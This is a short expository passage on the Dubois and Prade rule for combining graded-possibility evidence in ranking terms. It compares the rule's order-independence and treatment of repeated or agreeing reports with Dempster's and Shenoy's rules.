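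Dubois and Prade offer a different rule for graded possibility, which is closely related to ranks. In terms of ranks, if some possibility has rank 0 both in your beliefs and in the new evidence, their rule gives each possibility the larger of its two ranks. The order of evidence then doesn't matter, and hearing the same report twice has the same effect as hearing it once, so the rule avoids the double counting that occurs under Dempster's and Shenoy's rules. But two independent witnesses who agree count for no more than the stronger one alone. If no possibility has rank 0 in both, the rule favours the newer evidence, so order can matter.
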